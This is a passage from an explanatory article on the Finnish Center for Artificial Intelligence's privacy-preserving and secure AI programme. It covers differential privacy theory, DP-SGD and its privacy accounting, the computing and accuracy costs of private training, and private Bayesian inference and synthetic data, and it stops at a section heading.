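# The privacy-preserving and secure AI research programme of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

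## What is the programme, and what does it mean by privacy?

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a research centre that brings university groups together with companies and public bodies. It runs seven research programmes. The fourth, "Privacy-preserving and secure AI" (R4), develops ways to train AI systems on personal data without exposing the people the data describes. Most of its methods are based on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm's output depends only weakly on any one person's data. Antti Honkela, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki, coordinates the programme.

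### The centre and its programmes

FCAI lists Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT, Finland's technical research centre, as its founders. VTT joined a little later than the others, and Aalto University's *Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence FCAI and VTT join forces* describes the two universities as the founders and VTT as a newcomer that brings contacts in industry. About 70 professors and their groups now work on the centre's agenda.

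FCAI's *Real AI for Real People in the Real World* sets three objectives for all this work. Data efficiency means AI that works when good data are scarce, costly or badly labelled. Trust and ethics covers systems that are secure and fair, preserve privacy, and resist manipulation and information theft. Understandability means that people should be able to see how a model reaches its output, and that the model should include some representation of its user. FCAI assigns the objectives to the programmes as follows.

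| Programme | Objectives | Coordinating professor |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Agile probabilistic AI | All three | Aki Vehtari, Aalto |
| R2 Simulator-based inference | Data efficiency, understandability | Jukka Corander, Helsinki |
| R3 Next-generation data-efficient deep learning | Data efficiency, understandability | Arno Solin, Aalto |
| R4 Privacy-preserving and secure AI | Data efficiency, trust and ethics | Antti Honkela, Helsinki |
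| R5 Interactive AI | Trust and ethics, understandability | Antti Oulasvirta, Aalto |
| R6 Autonomous AI | All three | Ville Kyrki, Aalto |
| R7 AI in society | Trust and ethics, understandability | Petri Ylikoski, Helsinki |

R4 falls under trust and ethics because privacy and security are part of how FCAI defines that objective. It also falls under data efficiency, even though a private algorithm usually learns less from a small dataset than a non-private one. According to FCAI's *Privacy-preserving and secure AI*, strong privacy protection should encourage people and institutions to share more data, which would ease the scarcity. For example, a hospital that will not hand over patient records might agree to release a model trained on them, or artificial records drawn from such a model, if it could state a limit on what the release reveals about any patient. This argument assumes that data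 holders will respond this way and that the protected release will stay accurate enough to be useful. Much of R4's technical work addresses the problem of accuracy.

The programme says it focuses on DP, especially for Bayesian machine learning, which represents a model's uncertainty as probability distributions. It also covers cryptography and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. The applications range from health data to general deep learning. In its overview of all seven programmes, FCAI describes R4 differently, as security and privacy research that starts from realistic models of an adversary and produces tools for practitioners.

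Eleven groups take part, six at the University of Helsinki and five at Aalto. Several of their leaders also run other parts of FCAI. Samuel Kaski of Aalto directs the whole centre, Vehtari and Corander coordinate R1 and R2, Arto Klami leads an applied programme on easy and privacy-preserving modelling tools, and Pekka Marttinen leads the one on healthcare. The other participants are Pan Hui, Sasu Tarkoma and Nikolaj Tatti in Helsinki, and Janne Lindqvist and Jaakko Lehtinen at Aalto. Lehtinen also works at the chip company NVIDIA. Many of the group leaders are Bayesian statisticians, which helps explain why the programme leans towards Bayesian methods.

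FCAI also hosts the Finnish unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of more than 40 such units. A separate institute grew out of this. FCAI's *ELLIS Institute Finland* dates its founding to December 2024, which made it the network's second institute, after Tübingen, and projects full operation for 2032. Kaski also directs the institute, and FCAI (2025) reported that it had recruited ten principal investigators in its first year. Kaski described its focus as AI for transforming research and development, teamwork between humans and AI, and new science. Privacy is not on that list, so R4 seems to be connected to the institute more by shared people and a shared host than by a common research agenda. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is closer to R4 in subject. It is an EU-funded research network that includes the University of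 Helsinki as a partner.

### Funding, and what happens after 2026

FCAI is a Finnish Flagship, one of a small number of research clusters that the Academy of Finland (since renamed the Research Council of Finland) selects and funds under that title. Its first term ran for four years from January 2019, with a grant of €8.3 million according to the University of Helsinki's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland*. For the second term, which lasts until the end of 2026, FCAI reported that slightly over €11 million had been reserved. The Academy had by then confirmed half and was to grant the rest in early 2025.

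Together the two grants come to at most about €19 million, which is under 8 per cent of the total budget that FCAI put at roughly €250 million over eight years. The end of a flagship term is therefore probably a greater threat to the shared agenda and the coordination than to the research groups.

FCAI could not renew its flagship status without competing for it. The Research Council of Finland's *New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026* (2025) announced a single competition in which flagships ending in 2026 and consortia that had never held the status would have equal chances. In April, the Council's *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call* (2026) reported the number of applications and the €60 million set aside for the first four-year period.

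In November 2026, the Research Council of Finland chose six flagships, on inequality, global health threats, AI expertise, the study of emotions, a just transition to hydrogen, and connected intelligence and networks (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). The flagship on AI expertise is FCAI-X. Aalto University coordinates it, and the University of Turku (Turun yliopisto) is a partner. Aalto describes FCAI-X's task as developing new AI methods (Aalto-yliopisto, *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, 2026).

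The flagships received an average of €10 million each from the €60 million, but the amounts varied. The two flagships that Turku leads received more than €11 million and more than €7.8 million, both for 1 January 2027 to 30 April 2031. If FCAI-X has the same funding period, it will take over the day after FCAI's second term ends.

It is unclear whether R4 will go with it. Neither the Council's nor Aalto's summary of the decision mentioned R4 or any other research programme, and a new flagship may well organise its work differently. FCAI is still active in the subject, and its latest news includes a study of how much computing it takes to train deep learning models under differential privacy.

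### Differential privacy

Removing names from data does not make the results safe to publish. Suppose a firm with 50 employees announces that their average monthly salary is €4,000. A month later one person joins, and the firm announces an average of €4,020 for 51 employees. The total payroll has risen from €200,000 to €205,020, so the two averages together reveal that the newcomer earns €5,020.

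Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a defence against this kind of inference. The idea is to put randomness into the computation, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person was in the data. The definition compares neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

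$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The condition holds for every pair, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped. The firm's exact averages do not meet it, because an output of €4,020 has probability one when the data contain the newcomer's true salary and probability zero when they contain any other salary.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whoever is in the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. One person can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Because this factor grows exponentially, a guarantee of ε = 10 rules out little in theory, regardless of how well actual attacks perform.

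Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure. An algorithm that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, independently of the others, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. But if the database holds a million people and δ is one in a million, the algorithm still exposes one person on average. Researchers therefore want δ to be well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

"Differing in one person's data" can also mean more than one thing. In some papers, neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one person, and in others by the replacement of one person with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε in the first sense (with δ = 0) gives only 2ε in the second. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a person's data. If a patient has ten hospital visits on file and the algorithm treats each visit as a separate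 individual, the stated ε applies to a single visit, not to the patient's whole record. Readers need to know which conventions were used before they can meaningfully compare two published values of ε.

### A worked case: randomised response

The simplest private algorithm is older than the definition. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to survey people on embarrassing subjects by randomising some of their answers. In one common version, the respondent tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. The answer is truthful with probability 0.75, because the respondent has to tell the truth half the time and gives the true answer by chance in half of the remaining cases.

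Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 0.25. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for the answer no. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, with δ = 0.

The number means that hearing the response can multiply an observer's prior odds that the true answer was yes by at most 3, so the respondent can always deny that it was. An observer who started at 50 per cent can end up at most 75 per cent sure, and one who started at 1 per cent can reach about 3 per cent.

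The survey still gives a usable estimate because the analyst knows how the noise is distributed. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. An analyst who gets 400 yes answers from 1,000 people solves for p and gets 30 per cent. The standard error of that estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, against about 1.4 for a survey in which everyone tells the truth. To match the truthful survey's precision, the analyst would need about 4,600 respondents instead of 1,000.

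This complicates R4's contribution to data efficiency. Privacy at this level removes more than three quarters of the sample's value, so the promised gain in sharing has to outweigh that loss. The loss is smaller when a trusted party collects the true answers and adds noise once to the total, because the same noise then protects everyone. But respondents have to trust the collector, which randomised response doesn't require.

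### Two properties that make it usable

Real projects query the same data many times, and the privacy loss accumulates, an effect called composition. If one release satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and a second, with fresh randomness, satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP, then the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP. When both deltas are zero, this follows because the probability ratio for the pair of outputs is the product of the two separate ratios, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If a clinic publishes ten statistics at ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy loss is at most ε = 1. The simple sum is a valid upper bound but often overestimates the loss. Privacy accountants are methods for computing a tighter total, and they matter a great deal when training takes thousands of steps.

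The other property is immunity to post-processing. Once an algorithm has produced a private output, nobody can weaken the guarantee by computing on that output, provided they do not go back to the data. This is because, for any function f of the output, "f(M(D)) lands in T" is the same event as "M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f sends to T", and the definition already bounds the probability of every such set. The survey analyst's correction from 40 to 30 per cent therefore does not weaken the guarantee. Similarly, if a model is trained privately, every prediction from it is private, and so is any artificial dataset later drawn from it. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's skill, computing power or other information.

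### What it does not promise

Differential privacy does not stop an analyst from learning facts about a population that also apply to a participant. For example, a medical study might find that smokers run a high risk of lung cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain participant smokes might then raise that person's premium. The study would have harmed the participant even if it satisfied DP with a very small epsilon. If the person had not taken part, the study would almost certainly have reached the same finding and the insurer would still have raised the premium.

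The guarantee covers only the difference that taking part makes to what others can learn about a person. No useful study could promise that nobody will learn anything new about its participants. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, for example, people learn something about every smoker, including those who didn't take part.

The definition also fits relatives and households less well, because their data are often similar and one person may supply what another withholds. Protection for a group weakens by a known amount. When δ = 0, an algorithm that gives each individual a guarantee of ε gives a group of k people a guarantee of kε. With ε = 0.5, a family of four has a joint guarantee of 2, so changing all their data can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 7.4, compared with 1.6 for one member.

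DP also does not protect the raw records while they are stored on a server or sent between institutions. Access controls, encryption and secure multi-party computation do that, but they hide only the inputs and leave the result unchanged. Even if the firm in the salary example had computed both averages under flawless encryption, anyone could still use them to calculate the newcomer's salary.

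## How are models trained privately, and how is their privacy loss calculated?

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The algorithm takes a batch of training examples, calculates how to change each model parameter to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the process with another batch. An unusual example can change the parameters enough to leave a trace in the finished model. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) limits how much each example can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise to mask that contribution. Two groups proposed versions of it in 2012 and 2013, and in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues used it to train deep networks with single-digit values of ε. R4's researchers have worked on calculating how much privacy the algorithm provides, and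 how much it increases computing time and reduces accuracy.

### One step of DP-SGD

1. The algorithm puts each training example into the batch independently with a fixed probability q. This is Poisson subsampling, and it makes the batch size vary from step to step.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips any that is longer than a bound C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
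3. It adds the clipped gradients together.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size b and moves the parameters a small distance against it.

With parameters θ, step size η, batch B and example gradients g, the whole step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

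Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. At σ = 1.5, that is at most two thirds of the noise's standard deviation, so an observer of the noisy sum learns little about whether the example was there. Random sampling also helps, because the observer doesn't know which steps used a given example. If q is 0.01, the example is left out of 99 steps in 100 on average.

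Training takes thousands of steps, and each one adds to the privacy loss. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) includes a test case with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5 and 10,000 steps, for which the true δ at ε = 1 is about 0.05. One such step has an ε of roughly 0.066 at δ = 0.000005, so simple addition over 10,000 steps gives an ε of about 660 at the same total δ of 0.05. A δ that large would be useless in practice, but the example shows why nobody adds up the steps this way. Doing so would lead an analyst either to conclude that the model had no privacy or to add far more noise than necessary.

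### The Fourier accountant

The programme's accountant tracks a whole privacy loss distribution (PLD), while simple addition tracks only two numbers. Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi (2018) developed the idea of the PLD, later working with David Sommer (2019). Koskela and colleagues adapted it to continuous outputs and found a fast way to do the calculation.

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its probability with a given person in the data, divided by its probability without that person. The output is random, so the loss is random as well, and the PLD is its distribution. For DP-SGD, the worst case reduces to a comparison in one dimension. Without the person, the output t comes from a normal distribution centred at 0 with variance σ². With the person, it comes from the same distribution with probability 1 − q and from one centred at 1 with probability q. The loss at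 t is then

$$s = \ln\left(q\, e^{(2t-1)/(2\sigma^2)} + 1 - q\right).$$

The losses of successive steps add up. The distribution of a sum of independent random quantities is the convolution of their distributions, so the accountant convolves together one copy of the PLD per step. To do this quickly, it truncates the PLD to a finite range, divides the range into n points (five million in some of the experiments) and applies the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n² for a direct calculation. Convolution becomes ordinary multiplication after the transform. For 10,000 identical steps, the accountant transforms the PLD once, raises each entry to the 10,000th power and transforms back.

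It then reads off δ from the combined distribution, here written ω_k:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \int_{\varepsilon}^{\infty} \left(1 - e^{\varepsilon - s}\right) \omega_k(s)\, ds.$$

The formula follows from the definition of DP, in which δ has to cover any part of an output's probability with the person that exceeds e^ε times its probability without them. An output with loss s is e^s times as likely with the person as without. There is an excess only if s is above ε, and it is then a fraction 1 − e^(ε−s) of the output's probability with the person. The accountant repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and keeps the larger δ.

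Randomised response is simple enough to do by hand. In the coin-toss survey, a respondent whose true answer is yes produces a loss of ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. No loss exceeds ln 3, so δ is 0 at ε = ln 3. Suppose the same person answers twice, with fresh coin tosses. The total loss is 2 ln 3 with probability 9/16, 0 with probability 6/16 and −2 ln 3 with probability 1/16. At ε = ln 3 only the first of these counts, and it gives

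$$\delta = \frac{9}{16}\left(1 - e^{\ln 3 - 2\ln 3}\right) = \frac{9}{16} \cdot \frac{2}{3} = 0.375.$$

To bring δ back to 0, ε has to rise to 2 ln 3, the same value that simple addition gives, so after two uses the PLD improves little on simple addition. After a hundred uses, simple addition gives an ε of about 110. The total loss reaches that value only if all hundred answers are truthful, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. A tiny δ covers that case, and a much smaller ε is enough for the rest.

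### How tight the totals are

Abadi and colleagues had already introduced the moments accountant, which bounds averages of exponentials of the privacy loss. Rényi differential privacy later turned this approach into a general theory. Both methods discard part of the distribution and lose some precision when converting their results into ε and δ. Koskela and colleagues compared the methods at q = 0.01 for up to 10,000 steps. The Fourier accountant gave a smaller ε than the moments accountant, but only slightly smaller than the best Rényi bound. Both older methods performed worst when there were few steps. Meiser and Mohammadi's program, Privacy Buckets, came close to the Fourier accountant at some settings but always took much longer.

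The 2019 method only estimated part of its numerical error, and even a slight underestimate of δ would make the stated privacy guarantee false. Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*, fixed this by rounding. Rounding every privacy loss up to the next grid point can only make δ too high, and rounding every loss down can only make it too low. They also derived a limit on the error from cutting off the range of losses. Together, these steps give strict upper and lower bounds on δ, which move closer together as the grid gets finer.

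The same paper covers noise that takes only discrete values, which matters because computers can't represent true Gaussian noise exactly, and the rounding can weaken the privacy guarantee. For one discrete alternative, the binomial mechanism, the new accountant allowed up to 75 per cent less noise variance than earlier bounds did at equal privacy. The earlier analysis had overestimated the mechanism's privacy loss, so users would have added more noise than they needed and lost accuracy. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) then extended the method to sequences whose steps differ, for example when the noise level changes during training.

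The code is public under the name PLD-Accountant. The group's page at the University of Helsinki describes its own work as the basis of the numerical accountants in open-source libraries from Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though "basis" could mean anything from shared code to a shared method. Part of the credit belongs to Sommer, Meiser and Mohammadi, who had already shown that convolving PLDs gives the exact total.

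### What private training costs in computing

The calculated privacy loss is valid only if the training code samples batches in the way assumed in the calculation. Poisson subsampling is hard to implement efficiently because its batches vary in size, and code runs fastest on hardware with batches of one size. Many implementations instead shuffle the data and split it into equal batches, so their actual guarantees may be significantly weaker than reported. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) therefore reimplemented the main methods with proper Poisson subsampling before measuring their speed.

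They trained ten image classifiers, some vision transformers and some ResNets, with 5.7 million to 929 million parameters. Each run lasted four steps with about 25,000 images per step, enough to measure speed but not accuracy. Private training with Opacus, the standard DP library for the PyTorch framework, processed 2.6 to 3.2 times fewer images per second than ordinary training for the transformers, and 4 to 8 times fewer for the ResNets.

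Most of the delay in DP-SGD comes from clipping, which requires a separate gradient for each image. Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, which a graphics processor computes very efficiently. In one profile, computing separate gradients raised the time for the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients, from 164 to 681 milliseconds. The separate gradients also take up memory, so a 40-gigabyte processor that could hold 268 images at once in ordinary training could hold only 35 with DP-SGD.

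Much of this overhead is avoidable. Ghost clipping finds the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient, then reweights the examples so that a second pass gives the clipped sum. It roughly halved the overhead and raised the number of images that fit in memory to 257. The group's own version uses JAX, a framework that compiles code for a fixed batch size and normally recompiles whenever the size changes. To avoid this, the group always processes full batches and masks out the surplus images, which keeps the sampling correct. This version was about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch. That ratio compares two frameworks, though, so it probably understates the slowdown relative to equally well compiled non-private training.

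Private training also scaled better across many processors. On 80 processors it reached 69 per cent of the ideal speed, against 53 per cent for ordinary training, mainly because each processor worked more slowly and so put less strain on the network. None of these ratios includes all the extra computation, because DP-SGD also tends to need larger batches and longer training to reach good accuracy, and so has to process more images.

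### What it costs in accuracy

In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of accuracy on very small datasets, where it should be worst. They fine-tuned two networks, already trained on a large public image collection, on private data, varying ε, the number of examples per class and how much of the network could change. FCAI's flagship grant supported both this study and the one on computing requirements.

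To match the accuracy of non-private models trained on 5 or 10 examples per class, private models needed on average about 4 to 8 times as many examples at ε = 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. If 10 photographs of each object are enough without privacy, matching that accuracy at ε = 1 would take about 200 when training changes only the final layer and about 350 when it changes the whole network.

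Accuracy also depended on how closely the private images resembled the public ones. With 100 examples per class and ε = 1, the best model correctly classified more than 90 per cent of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy was just over 20 per cent with the same number of examples, even at the weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 2. Guessing among the ten digits would give about 10 per cent. A hospital with unusual scans would probably get results closer to those on SVHN.

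FiLM adapters fine-tune a network by rescaling and shifting the signals inside it, which changes less than 0.05 per cent of the pretrained parameters. Their accuracy under DP was close to or better than that of full fine-tuning. They also suit federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model and send only updates to a server. On FLAIR, a benchmark of photographs from about 50,000 users, FiLM raised average precision from 44.3 to 51.9 per cent at ε = 2 and cut each update from 11.2 million parameters to 17,000. The privacy guarantee in this test covers everything a user contributes.

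The privacy guarantees in the small-data experiments are weaker than their ε values alone suggest. Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of examples, which is common practice but too large for a strong guarantee. They also did not count the privacy loss from choosing the training settings, which took 20 trials on the private data. Stricter accounting would probably raise the multipliers. The multipliers describe tiny datasets, though, and shouldn't be applied to large ones, where the same noise is spread over many more examples.

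At ε = 1, R4's data-efficiency argument would hold for a very small project only if privacy protection attracted at least twenty times as many contributors.

### Setting the accuracy first

Normally an analyst picks ε, trains the model and then finds out how accurate it is. In 2017, Katrina Ligett and colleagues proposed the reverse, where the analyst sets a minimum accuracy and the algorithm looks for the smallest ε that reaches it. The final ε then depends on the private data, so the ordinary definition of DP, which fixes ε in advance, no longer applies. Researchers call the replacement definitions "ex-post".

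Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, found a flaw in one of these definitions. That definition lets the privacy loss exceed the reported ε with a small probability δ. Its guarantee is not immune to post-processing, because merging two possible outputs into one can produce a result that violates the definition, even without further access to the data. Ligett's original definition is immune, but it doesn't support Gaussian noise.

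Their alternative makes the reported ε part of the algorithm's output. For neighbouring datasets D and D′ and a chosen order α greater than 1, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,\varepsilon) \sim M(D')}\left[e^{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}\left(\frac{p_{M(D)}(y,\varepsilon)}{p_{M(D')}(y,\varepsilon)}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

The fraction is the ratio of an output's probabilities under the two datasets. An output that reveals a lot has a large ratio, which a larger reported ε must offset. If ε is constant, the condition becomes ordinary Rényi DP. The definition provably still holds after post-processing, and a group working in parallel proposed the same one.

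It also works with the Brownian mechanism, a method for releasing a statistic with heavy noise and then again with less. The noise in successive releases is correlated so that the latest release contains everything the earlier ones revealed. The total privacy loss is therefore that of the most accurate release, and the earlier, failed attempts add nothing to it.

The main experiment used artificial records generated from Adult, a standard census dataset, to train a classifier, whose accuracy was then checked on separate private data. The algorithm started at ε = 0.01 and worked up through seven values to 1, stopping when the classifier passed the accuracy threshold. Over 50 runs, it approximately met the accuracy target while keeping ε low. It could still stop too early or too late, because the accuracy check has to be noisy too. The ε values here are for Rényi differential privacy at α =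 20, so they aren't directly comparable with the ε in an (ε, δ) guarantee.

This helps an analyst who knows how accurate a model must be to be useful. It is worse for the people whose data is used, because they can't know the final ε when they agree to take part, though they can be given an upper limit. Räisä and colleagues showed that if the algorithm can never report an ε above a fixed value, it also satisfies ordinary Rényi DP at that value. Comparing two such algorithms is harder, because each one's ε varies with the private data and the comparison may leak information.

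### How to report a guarantee

Even when a privacy accountant is exact, an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on a curve. For example, a mechanism might make a change in one person's data exactly as hard to detect, in the worst case, as the difference between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, given a single draw. Its ε is then about 3.1 at δ = 10⁻³, 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 6.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. All three pairs describe the same protection, so a company could make it look stronger by reporting only the first.

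*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting μ, the distance between the two normal distributions, instead of the pair (ε, δ). Honkela is a co-author, and an early version was titled *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*. The mechanism above has μ = 1, so an attacker who starts at even odds on whether someone is in the data can guess correctly at most 69 per cent of the time. This summary suits DP-SGD because the sum of thousands of small random losses is close to a normal distribution. It fits a single use of randomised response less well.

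*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) also criticises the freedom to choose δ, using the example of the 2020 US census, for which the reported pair is ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. It adds that a pair with δ above zero can't by itself rule out a catastrophic failure, even when the mechanism could never have one. It proposes still reporting ε but calculating it differently. Publishing the entire curve of (ε, δ) pairs would avoid the need to choose δ, but most readers would struggle to interpret or compare curves.

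Readers need more information about privacy than a single number can give. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a privacy label to include nine kinds of information, among them the unit of privacy, the mechanism, its settings and the results of empirical privacy tests.

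## Can private Bayesian inference and synthetic data support reliable conclusions?

A researcher studying whether diabetes raises the risk of death from a particular cause needs an estimate of the effect and a measure of how far off it could be. In Bayesian statistics, both come from the posterior, the probability distribution over a model's unknown quantities given the data. Noise added to protect privacy makes any estimate less certain, so a sound method has to report more uncertainty when there is more noise. The first general method from Honkela's group did not do this, and much of the group's later work tries to fix this.

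### Approximating a posterior privately

For most models nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, usually a Gaussian, and adjusts the mean and spread of q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela (2016), in *Differentially Private Variational Inference for Non-conjugate Models*, made a private version called DPVI. The quantity it maximises is a sum with one term for each of the N people:

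$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(x_i\mid\theta)\right]-\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)\right).$$

The first part is larger when parameters θ drawn from q make person i's data more probable. The second part subtracts a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior p(θ), which describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Each person has a separate term with its own gradient, so the clipping and noise of DP-SGD carry over almost unchanged. Once the algorithm has found q, anyone can draw from it as often as they like without further privacy loss.

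Jälkö and colleagues tested DPVI on Adult, which involves predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and on a smaller shellfish dataset. On both, classification with ε below 0.5 was nearly as accurate as without privacy. But a classifier can be accurate even if q is much too narrow, so this test could not show whether DPVI estimated uncertainty correctly.

DPVI also has practical problems. The analyst has to choose the clipping bound in advance, because every trial run on the data uses up some of the privacy budget. Clipping can also bias the result, because individual gradients stay large even when their sum is close to zero. *DPVIm* (2022) found that the original algorithm severely reduces accuracy by joining the gradients for the mean and the spread of q into one vector before clipping and adding noise.

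The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores possible parameter values in a random walk and can represent posteriors that are far from Gaussian. In private versions based on noisy gradients, every step adds to the privacy loss, so the analyst may have to stop before the walk has converged to the posterior. Heikkilä, Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela published a private MCMC method in 2019 whose privacy guarantee holds even if the walk has not converged.

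In 2022, Prediger and colleagues released d3p, a DPVI-based Python package for everyday use. The user writes a probabilistic model as a short program, and the package fits it privately.

### Synthetic data and the diabetes study

A privately fitted model can also generate records for artificial people. The data holder draws parameters from the private posterior, draws a record from the model with those parameters, and repeats this until the dataset is large enough. *Privacy-preserving data sharing via probabilistic modeling* (Jälkö, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such data would reproduce a published medical finding.

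The original data came from Finnish registers and covered 226,372 men and 208,148 women. An earlier study had found that people with diabetes were more likely to die of alcohol-related causes, and that the pattern differed between men and women. Jälkö and colleagues used DPVI to fit a mixture model, which describes the population as a blend of ten simpler groups, at ε = 1, 2 and 4 with δ = 10⁻⁶. They generated 100 synthetic datasets for each value of ε and repeated the earlier regression on each dataset. A dataset counted as a success only if all three treatment groups (tablets, insulin, and both) had a significantly higher risk of alcohol-related death than people without diabetes.

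The synthetic data usually reproduced the finding for men at ε = 1, but required ε = 4 to do so for women. The table shows the study's average regression coefficients converted to ratios, where 2 means twice the death rate of people without diabetes.

| Group | Deaths | Original data | Synthetic, ε = 1 | Synthetic, ε = 4 | Synthetic, no privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, tablets only | 1,052 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
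| Men, tablets and insulin | 66 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Men, insulin only | 480 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Women, tablets only | 254 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Women, tablets and insulin | 12 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Women, insulin only | 117 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

At ε = 1 the direction of every effect is right on average, but the ratio for women on insulin is less than half its original size. The data contain only 520 alcohol-related deaths among women, compared with 2,312 among men, and rare events are the hardest to preserve under DP. The women's result was also fragile in the original data, where about 30 per cent of Jälkö and colleagues' resamples failed the same significance test. Some of the errors in the table remain in the last column, so they are not due to privacy. A mixture of ten groups was too crude, and adding more groups improved the fit when there was no privacy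 noise.

The best model treated men and women separately, and likewise the living and the dead, so that no living person could have a cause of death. For men at ε = 1, its success rate was almost 40 per cent higher than that of a model without this built-in knowledge. But the reason for separating men and women came from the earlier study of the same data, and the holder of a dataset that nobody has analysed would have less knowledge to build into a model.

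Synthetic data are most useful when many people want to ask different questions. In a test using data on the apps installed by 66,754 phone users, the data holder could either release synthetic data once or divide the same privacy budget among separate noisy answers. With ten expected queries, the synthetic data were already more accurate.

The diabetes study measured how often true findings survived, but not how often false ones appeared. False findings were a concern because, at ε = 1, the coefficient for women on insulin varied between synthetic datasets with a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with a standard error of 0.135 in the original data. An analyst who receives only one synthetic dataset cannot see this variation.

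### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 have a condition, and the data holder adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the count before publishing it. The count would also vary from one sample to another, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. An analyst who ignores the added noise would report a 95 per cent interval of about ±28 people. Because the two sources of error are independent, their variances add up to 210 + 400 = 610. The total standard deviation is therefore about 24.7, and the interval should be about ±48. The ±28 interval would contain the true value only about 75 per cent of the time.

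Synthetic data make this worse. If the data holder uses the noisy count to generate 1,000 artificial people, generating them adds further sampling error, and the coverage of the ordinary interval falls to about 68 per cent. Generating more people doesn't help an analyst who treats them as real. With 100,000 of them, the interval shrinks to ±3 people per thousand and contains the true value about 9 per cent of the time.

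At the University of Turku, Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues examined the same danger in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024). They applied four common tests for differences between groups, including the t-test and the chi-squared test, to private synthetic versions of real-world data. A later paper on private inference cites their study as a warning that naive analysis produces too many false positives.

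### How NAPSU-MQ accounts for the noise

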